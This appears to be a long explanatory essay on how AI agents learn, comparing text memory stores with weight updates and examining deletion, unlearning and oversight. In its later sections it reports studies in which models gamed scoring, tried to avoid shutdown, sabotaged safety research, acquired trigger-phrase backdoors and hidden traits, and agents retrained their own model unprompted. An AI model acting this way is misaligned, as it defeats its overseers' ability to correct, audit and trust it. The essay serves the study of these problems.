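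Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, tested whether learning carries over to unfamiliar tasks. They used puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. An agent worked through 200 puzzles of 25 kinds, paying from a budget for wrong answers and for each example it requested. The researchers then froze it and gave it 100 new puzzles of the same kinds and 100 of kinds it had never seen. They measured the share of spending that its experience saved:

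S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U is the share of its budget the agent used, and U₀ is the share it used when the researchers wiped its memory before every puzzle. An agent that uses 60 percent of its budget instead of 80 has cut its use by a quarter.

| What Qwen3.5-9B kept | Saved on familiar kinds | Saved on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The examples it had paid for | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| A program for each kind of puzzle | 0.65 | 0.03 |
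| An adapter trained on a stronger model's moves | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Stored programs did at least as well as the adapter on familiar puzzles, but only the adapter made the agent better at unfamiliar ones. The adapter had a good teacher, GLM-5.3 Flash, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers had the same teacher write Qwen's notes in other runs. Those notes saved little or nothing on unfamiliar puzzles.

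Lenton and colleagues also tried to train Qwen by reinforcement learning and self-distillation, but neither worked. Their experiment is good evidence that a stronger model can pass on a general skill through weight updates that it can't pass on through notes, but weaker evidence that an agent could teach itself such a skill while working.

Models can build up skills through their own practice when the tasks have checkable answers. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) used GRPO to train a model with four billion weights on maths, science, tool use and coding, one after another. Its average score over a range of tests rose from 61.60 to 69.90. Its competition maths score was 44.67 after the maths stage and kept rising to 57.29 by the end of training, so the later subjects did not damage that skill. But the researchers chose the exercises. The shop's agent has only its tickets and ratings to learn from,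 and ratings can reward a bad habit.

### Stories, preferences and advice

An agent recalls what happened better from text than from weight updates. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?*, had language models play characters in *Hamlet*, with the names changed, and asked them factual questions after each episode. Llama-3.1-8B answered 58.0 percent correctly with the whole story so far in its context, and 47.0 percent with a summary. With the story put into its weights instead, it scored 25.6 percent using an adapter and 21.9 percent using knowledge editing.

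The gap was widest on questions about how relationships between characters had changed. All the methods got worse as the story went on, and knowledge editing declined the most. The test didn't include searching a store too large for the context window, so it shows how useful text is once it is in the context window, but not how reliably a search would find it.

The evidence on users' preferences is closer. *RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each session into a numerical code, merges the codes into a fixed-size memory and generates an adapter from that memory. On one test of preferences across sessions, Qwen3-8B scored 85.52 percent with this system and 72.54 percent with the full history in its context.

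On another test, the better method depended on how long ago the user had mentioned the preference:

| Turns of conversation since then | LightMem, a text store | RPMem, a generated adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.30% | 69.81% |
| 70 | 79.07% | 72.41% |
| 300 | 73.52% | 74.81% |

The text store got worse as the conversation grew. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes this as a general problem in which outdated and poor-quality records accumulate and searches increasingly return them. However, the adapter led by only 1.3 points at 300 turns, and it may have benefited from the researchers training its merging step on each benchmark's own training examples. Customers may also want their preferences in text so that they can check and change them.

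For general advice, the two approaches seem to complement each other. Xu, Dai and Zhang cite Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ParamMem*, as their most direct evidence for weights. These researchers trained a separate model to give advice on new problems, such as a list of likely mistakes in a programming task. The agent itself stayed frozen and read the advice in its context. They compared this with an agent that retrieved solutions to similar problems from a store. Both agents also kept notes on their failed attempts at the current problem. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were:

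| Test | Store of earlier solutions (%) | Trained adviser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.56 | 82.93 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.82 | 67.00 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 73.02 | 67.99 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 72.00 | 78.33 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (the same type) | 80.33 | 88.67 |

The adviser won four of the five tests, but it had learned from examples written by GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, while the store held the agent's own solutions. When Llama wrote the training examples itself, the adviser scored 78.05 percent on HumanEval, slightly below the store, but still led on HotpotQA with 76.33 percent. Using the adviser and the store together raised the scores to 86.59 percent on HumanEval and 83.33 percent on HotpotQA, and also gave the best result on MATH, 75.45 percent. An auditor could read each piece of advice this adviser gives, but not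 everything it has learned.

The better choice can also change as experience accumulates. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes a statistical test for choosing between the context and the weights. In one trial, on predicting air pressure around wing shapes, the test selected a trained model in every run with 128 example designs, but selected learning in context in two runs out of three with 32.

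### Could an agent invent a new field from its notes?

These experiments all cover things people already know how to do. Steven Byrnes argues that the context window fails when an agent has to go well beyond existing knowledge. In his view, a language model can use a set of concepts fluently only if its weights already contain nearly all of them, learned from many training examples of people using them properly. It can handle a few new concepts in its context because everything around them is familiar.

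Byrnes thinks that language models sealed off for the equivalent of a century, with very long context windows and no human help, couldn't produce a succession of new sciences. The argument is that a new field consists of many new concepts that depend on one another, and the next field builds on those. If a physicist from 1800 were given a modern paper on quantum field theory and a glossary, each definition would use other unfamiliar terms. After inventing a few fields in a row, a model with frozen weights would be in the same position when reading its own notes.

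Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm would know after millions of steps is to run those steps, changing the weights. A frozen model doesn't do this, so Byrnes also rejects the idea that a model could learn how to learn during training and then do all its later learning in context.

But he doesn't expect weight updates to be enough for language models either. He doubts that a closed group of these models could come up with useful new concepts and train itself on them. If he is right, open-ended discovery needs a different kind of AI, not just current agents with adapters added.

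In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay argues that most practical work doesn't need weight updates. At the end of each task, an agent would write short memories, which stay in its context window, and detailed documentation, which it can look up later. HunterJay distinguishes having the right information, which the notes provide, from being more intelligent, which comes with the next model. That model would also get the notes.

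HunterJay works through an example. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, it will take 50 days to fill the other half:

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50

By then a better model may be available to compress the notes. At the same rate per conversation, the shop's agent would fill the space in ten days, so it would have to write shorter memories and leave the details in documents. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026) argue in *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* that to handle a lifetime of context on fixed hardware, models will need attention mechanisms that themselves learn during use.

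HunterJay blames the weakness of early memory systems on models that were bad at writing and using notes, and suggests training models to do both. A model would write notes after finishing a task. Its reward would depend on how well a fresh copy used those notes on similar and unrelated tasks. HunterJay describes this as an untested sketch.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Byrnes's argument doesn't imply that the shop's agent needs weight updates to learn a returns policy, because the agent doesn't have to found a new science. HunterJay also relies on weight updates for deeper improvements, but developers make those updates between releases and can test the result. Byrnes's century-long experiment doesn't allow developers to help in this way.

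Evidence from 2026 partly supports HunterJay. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan and Taylor (2026) gave two frozen models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, a store of written rules drawn from feedback on their work. Both models became more successful as the store filled, while the same models without it stayed level. Each also did better than its own baseline when it read the other's store, so a new model may well be able to use an old one's notes. However, Tablan and Taylor work for a company that sells agent memory. Other results are also less encouraging. In the puzzle experiment, Qwen's own notes saved nothing even on familiar puzzles. GLM's saved 74 percent, but only after the researchers told it to check, save and reuse a program for each kind of puzzle.

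Byrnes's claim is harder to check. The closest evidence is the November 2026 puzzle experiment, because the agent had to work out unfamiliar rules for itself. Its notes and stored programs hardly helped with new kinds of puzzle, and attempts to train it on its own experience also failed. Both results fit Byrnes's view, but Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and the puzzles don't build on one another as the ideas of a new field do.

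In a discussion of the argument, a commenter cited an AI system that had just succeeded in mathematics and asked Byrnes why models couldn't teach themselves new concepts. Byrnes replied that the system relied on a proof checker, whereas people developed mathematics long before proof checkers existed. The question will stay open until someone tests models on a succession of new fields, each built on the one before.

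### How a gap in ability would create pressure

If weight updates made agents much better at their jobs, developers would find it hard to give them up for the sake of safety. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, the ability to learn step by step is a large part of what makes human workers valuable. The article quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, expected that scaling up existing systems would be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, in which case weight updates might never give agents a large advantage.

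The size of training's advantage would matter a lot. If each task the shop's agent fails takes up ten minutes of an employee's time, the 2.2-point advantage that Mirtaheri and colleagues measured would save under four hours of work per 1,000 tasks. An advantage of 20 points would save about 33 hours.

The shop would have to weigh any advantage against the costs of training, repeated safety tests and retraining for each new model. HunterJay adds that providers save money by processing many customers' requests together, which gets harder when each customer has different weights. A large advantage could easily justify these costs, though a small one probably wouldn't.

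The shop would also get most of the benefit, while other people would bear some of the risk. If its agent gradually became willing to write malware, the victims would probably be strangers. A developer that refused to offer weight updates would lose customers to one that offered them, even if both would prefer that nobody did. Rules that bind every developer could change that, and so could large customers that insist on agents they can audit.

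Pooling data across users strengthens the incentive to update weights. Lenton and colleagues found that their trained adapter did better on unfamiliar puzzles when it learned from two or four users at once. A provider with millions of customers would therefore have a reason to train on all of them, although this would make any one customer's influence harder to remove.

The pressure may be greatest inside AI companies. An agent that got better at research would help build its successor, and a company could use the agent without releasing it. Outsiders would find it hardest to see what such an agent had learned, or whether it had needed weight updates.

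### Where each kind of learning belongs

A tacit skill is one a person has but can't fully put into words, such as sensing that a polite customer is about to leave. The puzzle experiment is the closest test of such skills here, because the adapter improved the agent in a way the teacher's written notes did not.

| What the agent learns | Example | Where the evidence places it | Strength of the evidence |
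|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | A customer's code or new address | Store | Strong. Text clearly beat adapters and knowledge editing in the tests by Fan and colleagues and by Thede and colleagues. |
| Preferences | A customer wants evening deliveries | Store, especially for short histories | Mixed. The text store led after 10 and 70 turns, and the generated adapter was slightly ahead after 300. |
| Procedures | How to handle a damaged parcel | Store, as written steps, programs or records of past attempts | Fairly strong for familiar work. Records gave most of the gain that Mirtaheri and colleagues measured, and training added a little. |
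| Tacit skills | Sensing that a customer is about to leave | Weights, given a good teacher or checkable answers | Moderate. Lenton and colleagues found a clear advantage on unfamiliar puzzles, but with a small model and a stronger teacher. |
| New concepts | A new science, and another built on it | Unknown | Weak. Byrnes's argument favours weights over the context window, but he doubts that language models can do it either way. |

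## What happens to oversight when stored memories are trained into the weights?

An agent can write records in a text file by day and train on them at night. The shop's agent would then have a store for facts and weight updates for skills, much like the brain's two memory systems. AI researchers call the nightly training "consolidation", a term from neuroscience. Consolidation weakens the main safety argument for the file, because a lesson that began as a readable line may now also be in the weights, where deleting the line won't remove it.

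### What survives the loss of the hippocampus

In *Reactivation of Hippocampal Ensemble Memories During Sleep* (1994), Wilson and McNaughton found evidence that the hippocampus replays recent events. They recorded place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire when a rat is in a particular spot. Cells that fired together while a rat explored were more likely to fire together when it slept afterwards than when it had slept beforehand.

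If replay teaches the neocortex, then damage to the hippocampus should destroy less of a memory the longer after learning it occurs. Kim and Fanselow tested this in *Modality-Specific Retrograde Amnesia of Fear* (1992). They sounded a tone and gave rats foot shocks in a chamber, so the rats learned to fear both the tone and the chamber. They damaged the hippocampus in separate groups 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later, then measured how much the rats froze, a sign of fear. Rats with damage after one day no longer feared the chamber, while rats with damage after 28 days still did. All the groups still feared the tone, so the damage hadn't simply made them less fearful in general.

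Other experiments contradict this. Lehmann, Lacanilao and Sutherland, in *Complete or Partial Hippocampal Damage Produces Equivalent Retrograde Amnesia for Remote Contextual Fear Memories* (2007), found that after hippocampal damage rats lost their fear of a place even when the memory was months old. Nadel and Moscovitch had already proposed a rival theory in *Memory Consolidation, Retrograde Amnesia and the Hippocampal Complex* (1997), that a detailed memory of an event always needs the hippocampus and the neocortex acquires only general knowledge drawn from many events.

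On the older theory, the whole memory can outlive the fast store. On Nadel and Moscovitch's theory, only the general lesson can, so the shop would lose the customer's code, 4417, but keep the refund habit. Neither theory predicts what an AI agent would retain, because that depends on what its developer trains it on and for how long.

### Teaching a model to manage without its notes

The usual way to train stored text into a model's weights is context distillation. A teacher model answers with the text in its context window, and a student model learns to give the same answers without it. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), an early account of the method, the teacher and student start as the same model, so they initially differ only in whether the text is in their context.

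For an agent with a memory store, there are three steps:

1. Select the records, m. In *PEAM* (2026), for example, an agent that plays Minecraft keeps successful and corrected attempts in a store, and software decides which of them to train into adapters and when.
2. Generate training examples. The model, with weights θ₀, receives a request x with m in its context, and the software saves the answer or the probabilities of all possible answers.
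3. Train a copy of the model on the same requests without m, until its answers match.

The mismatch that training reduces is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another:

D_KL(p_θ₀(·|m,x) ‖ p_θ(·|x)) = Σ_y p_θ₀(y|m,x) log [p_θ₀(y|m,x) / p_θ(y|x)]

The sum runs over every possible answer y, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. In the earlier example, three refund tickets in the context window raised the chance of a refund offer from 10 to 47 percent. The divergence between those two distributions is about 0.45. After enough training, the divergence falls to zero, and the agent offers refunds 47 percent of the time even with no tickets in its context.

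The gap is much larger for the private code. With the record in its context, the teacher outputs 4417 almost every time, while the student would output it about once in 10,000 tries, which gives a divergence of about 9.2. Training therefore has the most to correct when a fact is arbitrary and the model is very unlikely to produce it by chance.

*Self-Updatable Large Language Models by Integrating Context into Model Parameters* (2024) uses this objective on sentences both related and unrelated to the new text. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reverses the divergence. The student generates its own answers, and training penalises it mainly for those to which the teacher assigns low probability. The student therefore learns the teacher's usual answers at the expense of its rarer ones. A seldom-used fact might fail to transfer as a result, but this is not a reliable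 way to delete it.

In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent retains of its experience when that experience is trained into its weights. Their agent tried each of 749 software tasks several times, with its earlier attempts in view. They then trained the agent on that experience and tested it on the same tasks without those attempts in view.

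| Condition | Software tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% |
| Experience in the context window | 76.4% |
| Ordinary training on the records themselves | 8.0% |
| Distillation, with the records removed | 51.4% |

Distillation kept (51.4 − 5.3) / (76.4 − 5.3), or about 65 percent, of what the records had added. On six text-adventure games it kept 93 percent. Gou and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of practice runs, but their experiment also shows that most of the benefit would remain if the records were deleted after consolidation. They tested skill at particular tasks, so the percentages don't measure how often a secret would survive deletion.

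Their training examples would also be hard to trace. At each step of a recorded attempt, the teacher read a condensed version of all the experience with that task, typically 60 to 600 turns, and wrote what it would do next. The student learned from these new decisions. A developer could log which condensed history the teacher read, but not which sentence in it changed the decision.

### A deletion request on day 30

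Suppose the customer gives her code on day 1, the shop trains its agent every night, and on day 30 she asks the shop to forget the code. If her record stayed in the memory store until then, the shop may have trained the agent on the code all 29 nights.

The refund habit could grow stronger each night. Suppose each retrieved ticket still doubles the odds of a refund, training copies the teacher perfectly, and each night's student becomes the next night's teacher:

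| Nights of training | Refund offers with no tickets in context | Refund offers with three tickets in context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 47% |
| 1 | 47% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

The same three tickets count again every night. If the shop always used the originally tested model as the teacher, the rate would stay at 47 percent. Real tickets and training would give less regular results, but the example shows how a mild influence could become a fixed habit without any new evidence.

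On day 30 the shop has several options, and none of them removes only what it wants to remove:

| What the shop does | Private code | Refund habit |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the records from the store | The agent may still know it | The agent still has it |
| Returns to the tested weights | Gone, if the store is clean too | Gone, along with every useful lesson in the weights |
| Repeats the 29 nights without her records | Gone, apart from copies in other records | Hardly changed, because other customers' tickets remain |

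Repeating the training is feasible for one small model. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes roughly 1.5 to 2.6 hours a night on eight processors, depending on the model, so 29 nights would take about 44 to 75 hours. But if the shop deleted raw conversations after training to protect people's privacy, it can't repeat the training with her data left out. The order of training matters too. *Always-On Agents* cites a theoretical result that unlearning after several stages of training depends on the path the training took, and most agents' stores don't record that path.

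Her data might also fade on its own. In RPMem, the adapter system from Zhao and colleagues, a gate sets how much of the old memory remains after each new session. If the gate kept 90 percent of the old memory each time, the first session would still contribute about 5 percent after 29 more sessions (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). We can't tell from that figure whether anyone could still recover the code.

If the customer had changed her code instead, the store would contain 9052, but the weights would still make the agent more likely to answer 4417. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists as an open question which should take priority when they conflict in systems that combine both kinds of memory.

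### Systems that train while the user is away

Xu, Dai and Zhang argue that agents need to learn in their weights, but they describe governed ways of consolidating stored experience as uncommon and still at an early experimental stage. Several research systems do now consolidate stored experience on a schedule.

Liu and colleagues built their system for personal assistants. At night, a second model rewrites the agent's flawed attempts, and the software tests the corrected steps in a simulated environment. The agent trains on the successful versions. It then practises by reinforcement learning, with the second model replacing one faulty step at a time. Each night's training uses only that day's records, so everything older remains only in the weights.

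They trained three models for three simulated days and tested them on tasks from all four days of the benchmark, including new ones. The prompts stated one of the user's preferences, hinted at past habits or gave no clue. With the smallest model, which has four billion weights, the overall scores out of 100 were:

| Method | One preference stated | No preference stated |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank, a text store | 20.9 | 23.5 |
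| MemEvolve, a text store | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| OpenClaw-RL, weight updates | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Sleep-Time Training | 40.8 | 39.3 |

The trained agent's score hardly fell without a reminder, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights had absorbed the user's preferences. But the other methods' scores also hardly fell, and one rose. The score multiplies task completion, efficiency and respect for preferences, so much of the trained agent's advantage may come from doing tasks better in general. The experiment is good evidence that nightly training can improve a small agent quickly, but weaker evidence that it stores personal preferences. The main tests didn't cover deletion or refusals of harmful requests.

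The Decoder describes another system, MetaClaw, from researchers at four US universities. When the agent fails at a task, the software writes a rule and immediately adds it to the prompt. Later it updates the weights by reinforcement learning, using the user's Google calendar, keyboard activity and sleeping hours to choose the time. The user could read the rule one afternoon, but the weights may also have changed by the next morning.

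*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a model with groups of weights that change at different speeds. At set intervals, the software consolidates memories by distilling what the faster group has learned into an enlarged, slower group. This is closer to how the brain works than a text file is, but the memories are never stored as text, so an auditor has nothing to read at any stage.

Saved conversations can also reach the weights more slowly, through the next model's training data. When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, it said it might use what people gave ChatGPT, including memories, to improve its models unless they opted out. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats, and said it would keep their chats for up to five years if they agreed. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't change models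 already trained on it. Both companies exclude business customers' data by default, so the shop's tickets would normally stay out of training.

A code mentioned once among trillions of words is unlikely to be recoverable. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce a passage more often the more copies of it their training data contained. A pattern that recurs in thousands of conversations, such as users rewarding refunds, is much more likely to affect the model.

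### Would it be enough to read the records first?

The records are still readable just before training, so the shop could inspect them then. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would make this fairly easy. The agent reads its records one at a time and adds general lessons to its notes. The system then distils those notes into the weights, releases the updated agent and collects new records.

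One version limits each set of notes to 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, which a person could read in 25 minutes. The system writes ten sets in parallel, so reading them all would take about four hours. In tests on two simple puzzle games, the extracted notes worked better than the raw records. The agent improved from round to round, and it did better after training than it had with the notes in its context. The shop might therefore gain from training only on a short text that someone has read.

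A reader could remove the code 4417 from those notes, along with dangerous instructions or commands that an attacker planted. But the reader can reject only what looks wrong at the time. On day 1 the code is accurate and useful, and nobody knows that the customer will want it deleted on day 30. Generous refunds may be the right response to a courier strike in December but a bad habit by February. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that repeated training can turn passing feedback and an agent's own mistakes into lasting behaviour.

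Xu, Dai and Zhang would keep information that may change or need to be deleted in a memory store, which would avoid most of the trouble with the code. This wouldn't help with the refund habit, which is the kind of general lesson people want to train into the weights.

A check before training also works only if the agent can't start training by itself. According to Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), agents doing routine software maintenance sometimes retrained and replaced the model they ran on, although nobody had told them to train anything.

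### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Even a careful reader of the records may not foresee what a model will learn from them. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated areas. Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. It then tested the model on questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6 percent.

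A control experiment showed that training on the insecure code was not enough by itself to make a model misaligned. In its training examples, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the assistant wrote the same sort of code without deceiving anyone. Consolidation software that condenses records could drop this kind of context. For example, a manager's approval of an unusual refund might appear in a ticket but not in its summary, which records only that the agent gave the refund and the customer was pleased.

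Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise. The shop could therefore test its agent after a night's training and miss a change that appears only with certain customers.

The refund habit is closer to a later experiment. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on about 1,000 examples of assistants gaming the scoring of harmless tasks, such as writing poems or simple functions. GPT-4.1 learned to game new kinds of scoring, but it also wrote about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down. An inspector reading the examples would have found assistants trying too hard for a good score, but nothing dangerous.

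MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic saw something similar with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it in real environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chats but not in agent tasks.

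These models learned from concentrated bad examples, while the shop's tickets are mostly honest customer service. This damage can also be easy to repair. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. They also found an internal feature, linked to toxic characters in the original training data, that predicted which models would become misaligned. A developer could check for it after each night's training.

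Text in the context window can have the same effect. Afonin and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025), put narrow bad examples in the prompts of three leading models. With 64 examples, the models gave broadly misaligned answers 2 to 17 percent of the time, and with 256 the rate reached 58 percent. Keeping bad records in a store therefore doesn't protect the agent while it reads them. The shop can get the old behaviour back by deleting those records, but only before consolidation.

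### Traits that pass through clean data

Subliminal learning is harder to detect by inspecting the training data, because the data can look entirely unrelated to what the model learns. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) demonstrated this effect.

Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano in its instructions that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards, although no list mentioned an animal.

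More worrying traits passed from teacher to student the same way. Researchers trained a teacher model on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the remaining lists. The student gave misaligned answers close to 10 percent of the time, compared with zero for the original model.

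The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student were different kinds of model. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why. If the teacher is a slightly changed version of the student's starting model, then a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

Consolidation meets that condition by design, since the teacher and the student start with the same weights. The owl experiment is also context distillation, where the line about owls is the memory m and the requests for numbers are x. On average, training on the teacher's sampled answers minimises the same KL divergence as training on its probabilities.

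The shop should therefore clean its records before the teacher reads them. If it instead generates the training examples first and then removes those that mention refunds, the remaining answers may still carry some of the habit, even if a reader checking each one would find nothing to remove. These answers are about parcel sizes and opening hours, but the model was reading refund tickets when it wrote them.

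When Cloud and colleagues put the number lists in a model's context window instead of training the model on them, it didn't pick up the preference. A record can thus be harmless when the agent reads it and still change the agent when used as training data. So testing the agent's safety while it reads a file wouldn't show how training on that file would change it.

Later work suggests that subliminal learning is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced it mostly to a small number of tokens that teachers with different preferences would have written differently. Leaving those tokens out of training largely stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. But they point out that the transfer is less surprising when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, as it does in some consolidation methods.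 Nobody has yet shown how strongly a habit like the shop's would spread this way during ordinary nightly training.

### Deleting from the store and the weights together

Once the same information is in both the memory store and the weights, removing it from only one may not last. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem backflow. If the shop removes 4417 from the weights but leaves a stored summary containing it, the agent can read the code again, and the next night's training can put it back into the weights. If the shop cleans only the store, the agent may produce the code from its weights in a conversation, which the software then saves as a new record.

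Their method starts with the store. The software blocks the deleted records from every search, follows the links to whatever the agent derived from them, and removes items that have no other source. It marks reflections as outdated and keeps items that other records still support. Only then does it train the weights, so that the training doesn't pick up the deleted material again. In simplified form, training minimises

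L(θ) = L_keep(θ) + λ D_KL(p_θ(·|x) ‖ p_random(·|x))

As in other unlearning methods, the first term preserves what the model learned from the data to be kept, and λ sets how much weight forgetting gets. The second term applies only to questions about the deleted data. It pulls the model's answers towards those of an untrained network with random weights, so the model becomes unsure instead of confidently wrong.

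Wang and colleagues tested this on an agent with eight billion weights that answered medical exam questions using a memory store. The agent had to forget 100 questions. They also measured how well someone could tell from the model's losses whether a question had been in its training data, on a scale where 0.5 means no better than guessing.

| What they cleaned | Correct on questions to forget | Correct on new questions | Telling old questions from new |
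|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.33% | 91.00% | 0.637 |
| The store only | 85.67% | 88.33% | 0.621 |
| The weights only | 74.33% | 91.00% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.00% | 92.50% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both the weights and the memory store gave the best result on every measure, but cleaning the weights accounted for most of the improvement. On the questions the agent was meant to forget, cleaning the store as well changed the score by about one question in 100. The agent also did much worse on those questions than on new ones of the same kind. An agent that had never seen them would probably have done about equally well on both, so this looks more like suppression than a return to the state before learning.

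They also ran the agent through a short cycle of storing, using, deleting and asking again. Searches for the deleted records found all of them before the deletion and none afterwards. The cycle didn't include weeks of further use and training, when backflow would matter most to the shop.

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of removing information from only the weights. They applied three unlearning methods to two models, then gave each model a memory store. The models' answers about the authors they were meant to forget moved closer to the correct ones in five of the six cases. In the clearest case, unlearning had cut the overlap with the correct wording from 43.6 to 16.8 percent. Adding the store raised it to 30.1 percent, and adding a search tool as well raised it to 36.9 percent.

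But the store may not have supplied the missing facts. In that same case, unlearning had also badly damaged the model's answers about authors it was meant to remember, and the store and the search tool improved those answers even more, from 19.1 to 63.0 percent. Some of the recovery on the forgotten authors may therefore have come from the model regaining its ability to answer questions properly. Whatever the cause, one method seemed to make this model forget the most when Lin and colleagues tested the model alone, yet it made the model forget the least in the complete agent. The shop would have to test its agent with the store and tools attached.

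The shop would also have to keep testing, because later conversations or updates might restore a deleted memory. Xu and colleagues note in their survey of unlearning that an earlier test, which used random strings hidden in chat histories, didn't check for this. The blocklist in Wang and colleagues' method identifies deleted records by record number. If the weights still hold the code 4417 and the agent mentions it in a new conversation, the record of that conversation gets a new number that isn't on the list. A filter could look for the code itself, but then the shop would have to keep a copy of what it promised to forget. Storing only a hash, a scrambled version of the code, wouldn't help much, because anyone who obtained the hash could try all 10,000 four-digit codes until one matched.

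## Which designs keep learned knowledge separable?

The customer's code is hard to erase once both the memory store and the weights contain it. Some designs avoid this problem by keeping what an agent learns out of its shared weights, or in a part of them that a developer can find again. These designs range from language models that look up facts in a database to networks that change some of their weights as they process input.

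### Models that look up their facts

An ordinary agent with a memory store still has many facts in its weights, and these can contradict the store. A limited memory language model learns during its original training to look facts up instead of storing them in its weights. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version.

Software first marks the facts in the training text, such as dates and place names. Training then minimises

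L = −Σ log P(xₜ | earlier text) + 0.25 L_search

where the sum covers every word xₜ outside the marked facts. The model pays no penalty for failing to predict a fact, so it has little reason to memorise it. L_search trains it to find the right database entry. When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a special marker, and the software uses the model's internal numbers at that point as a search query. It inserts the closest match into the text, and the model carries on writing.

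The search keys are numerical, but the facts are text with a link to the source document, so a person can read, edit or delete a fact without changing the weights. With this design, a model with only 360 million weights correctly answered 21.7 percent of a set of hard factual questions, about as many as GPT-4o-mini and more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its general language understanding was similar to that of a standard model of its size.

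Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether deleting a database entry really removes the fact. They used an earlier model of this type, with 382 million weights, and made 12,228 deletions. Each time they removed the fact together with every entry that stated it under another name. With lookups switched off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11 percent of cases, or about 13 times. With lookups on, the result depended on what else was in the database:

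| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The one released with the model | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Each fact stored once | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar facts with different answers added | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Other facts with the same answer added | about 33% | 13.6% |

In one case from the last row, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. An entry naming it as the seat of government remained, and the model used it to answer correctly. With this kind of database, the model gave about two-fifths as many correct answers after deletion as before. Part of the problem may have been a setting that made the software return the closest entry even when nothing in the database was a good match.

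The figure of 0.11 percent may also make the weights look emptier than they are. With lookups off, a search returned "unknown", which could have discouraged the model from answering. Feldman and colleagues instead prevented their model from starting a lookup, so it had to answer from its weights:

| Test | Standard model (%) | With database (%) | Database off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
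| PopQA (lesser-known subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |

All the models in this table have 360 million weights and were trained on the same Wikipedia text. On the first two tests, the model without its database did nearly as well as the standard one, though both scored low. On the third, it still completed more than a quarter of the statements. Some of these answers may be good guesses, but the database clearly doesn't hold everything the model learned.

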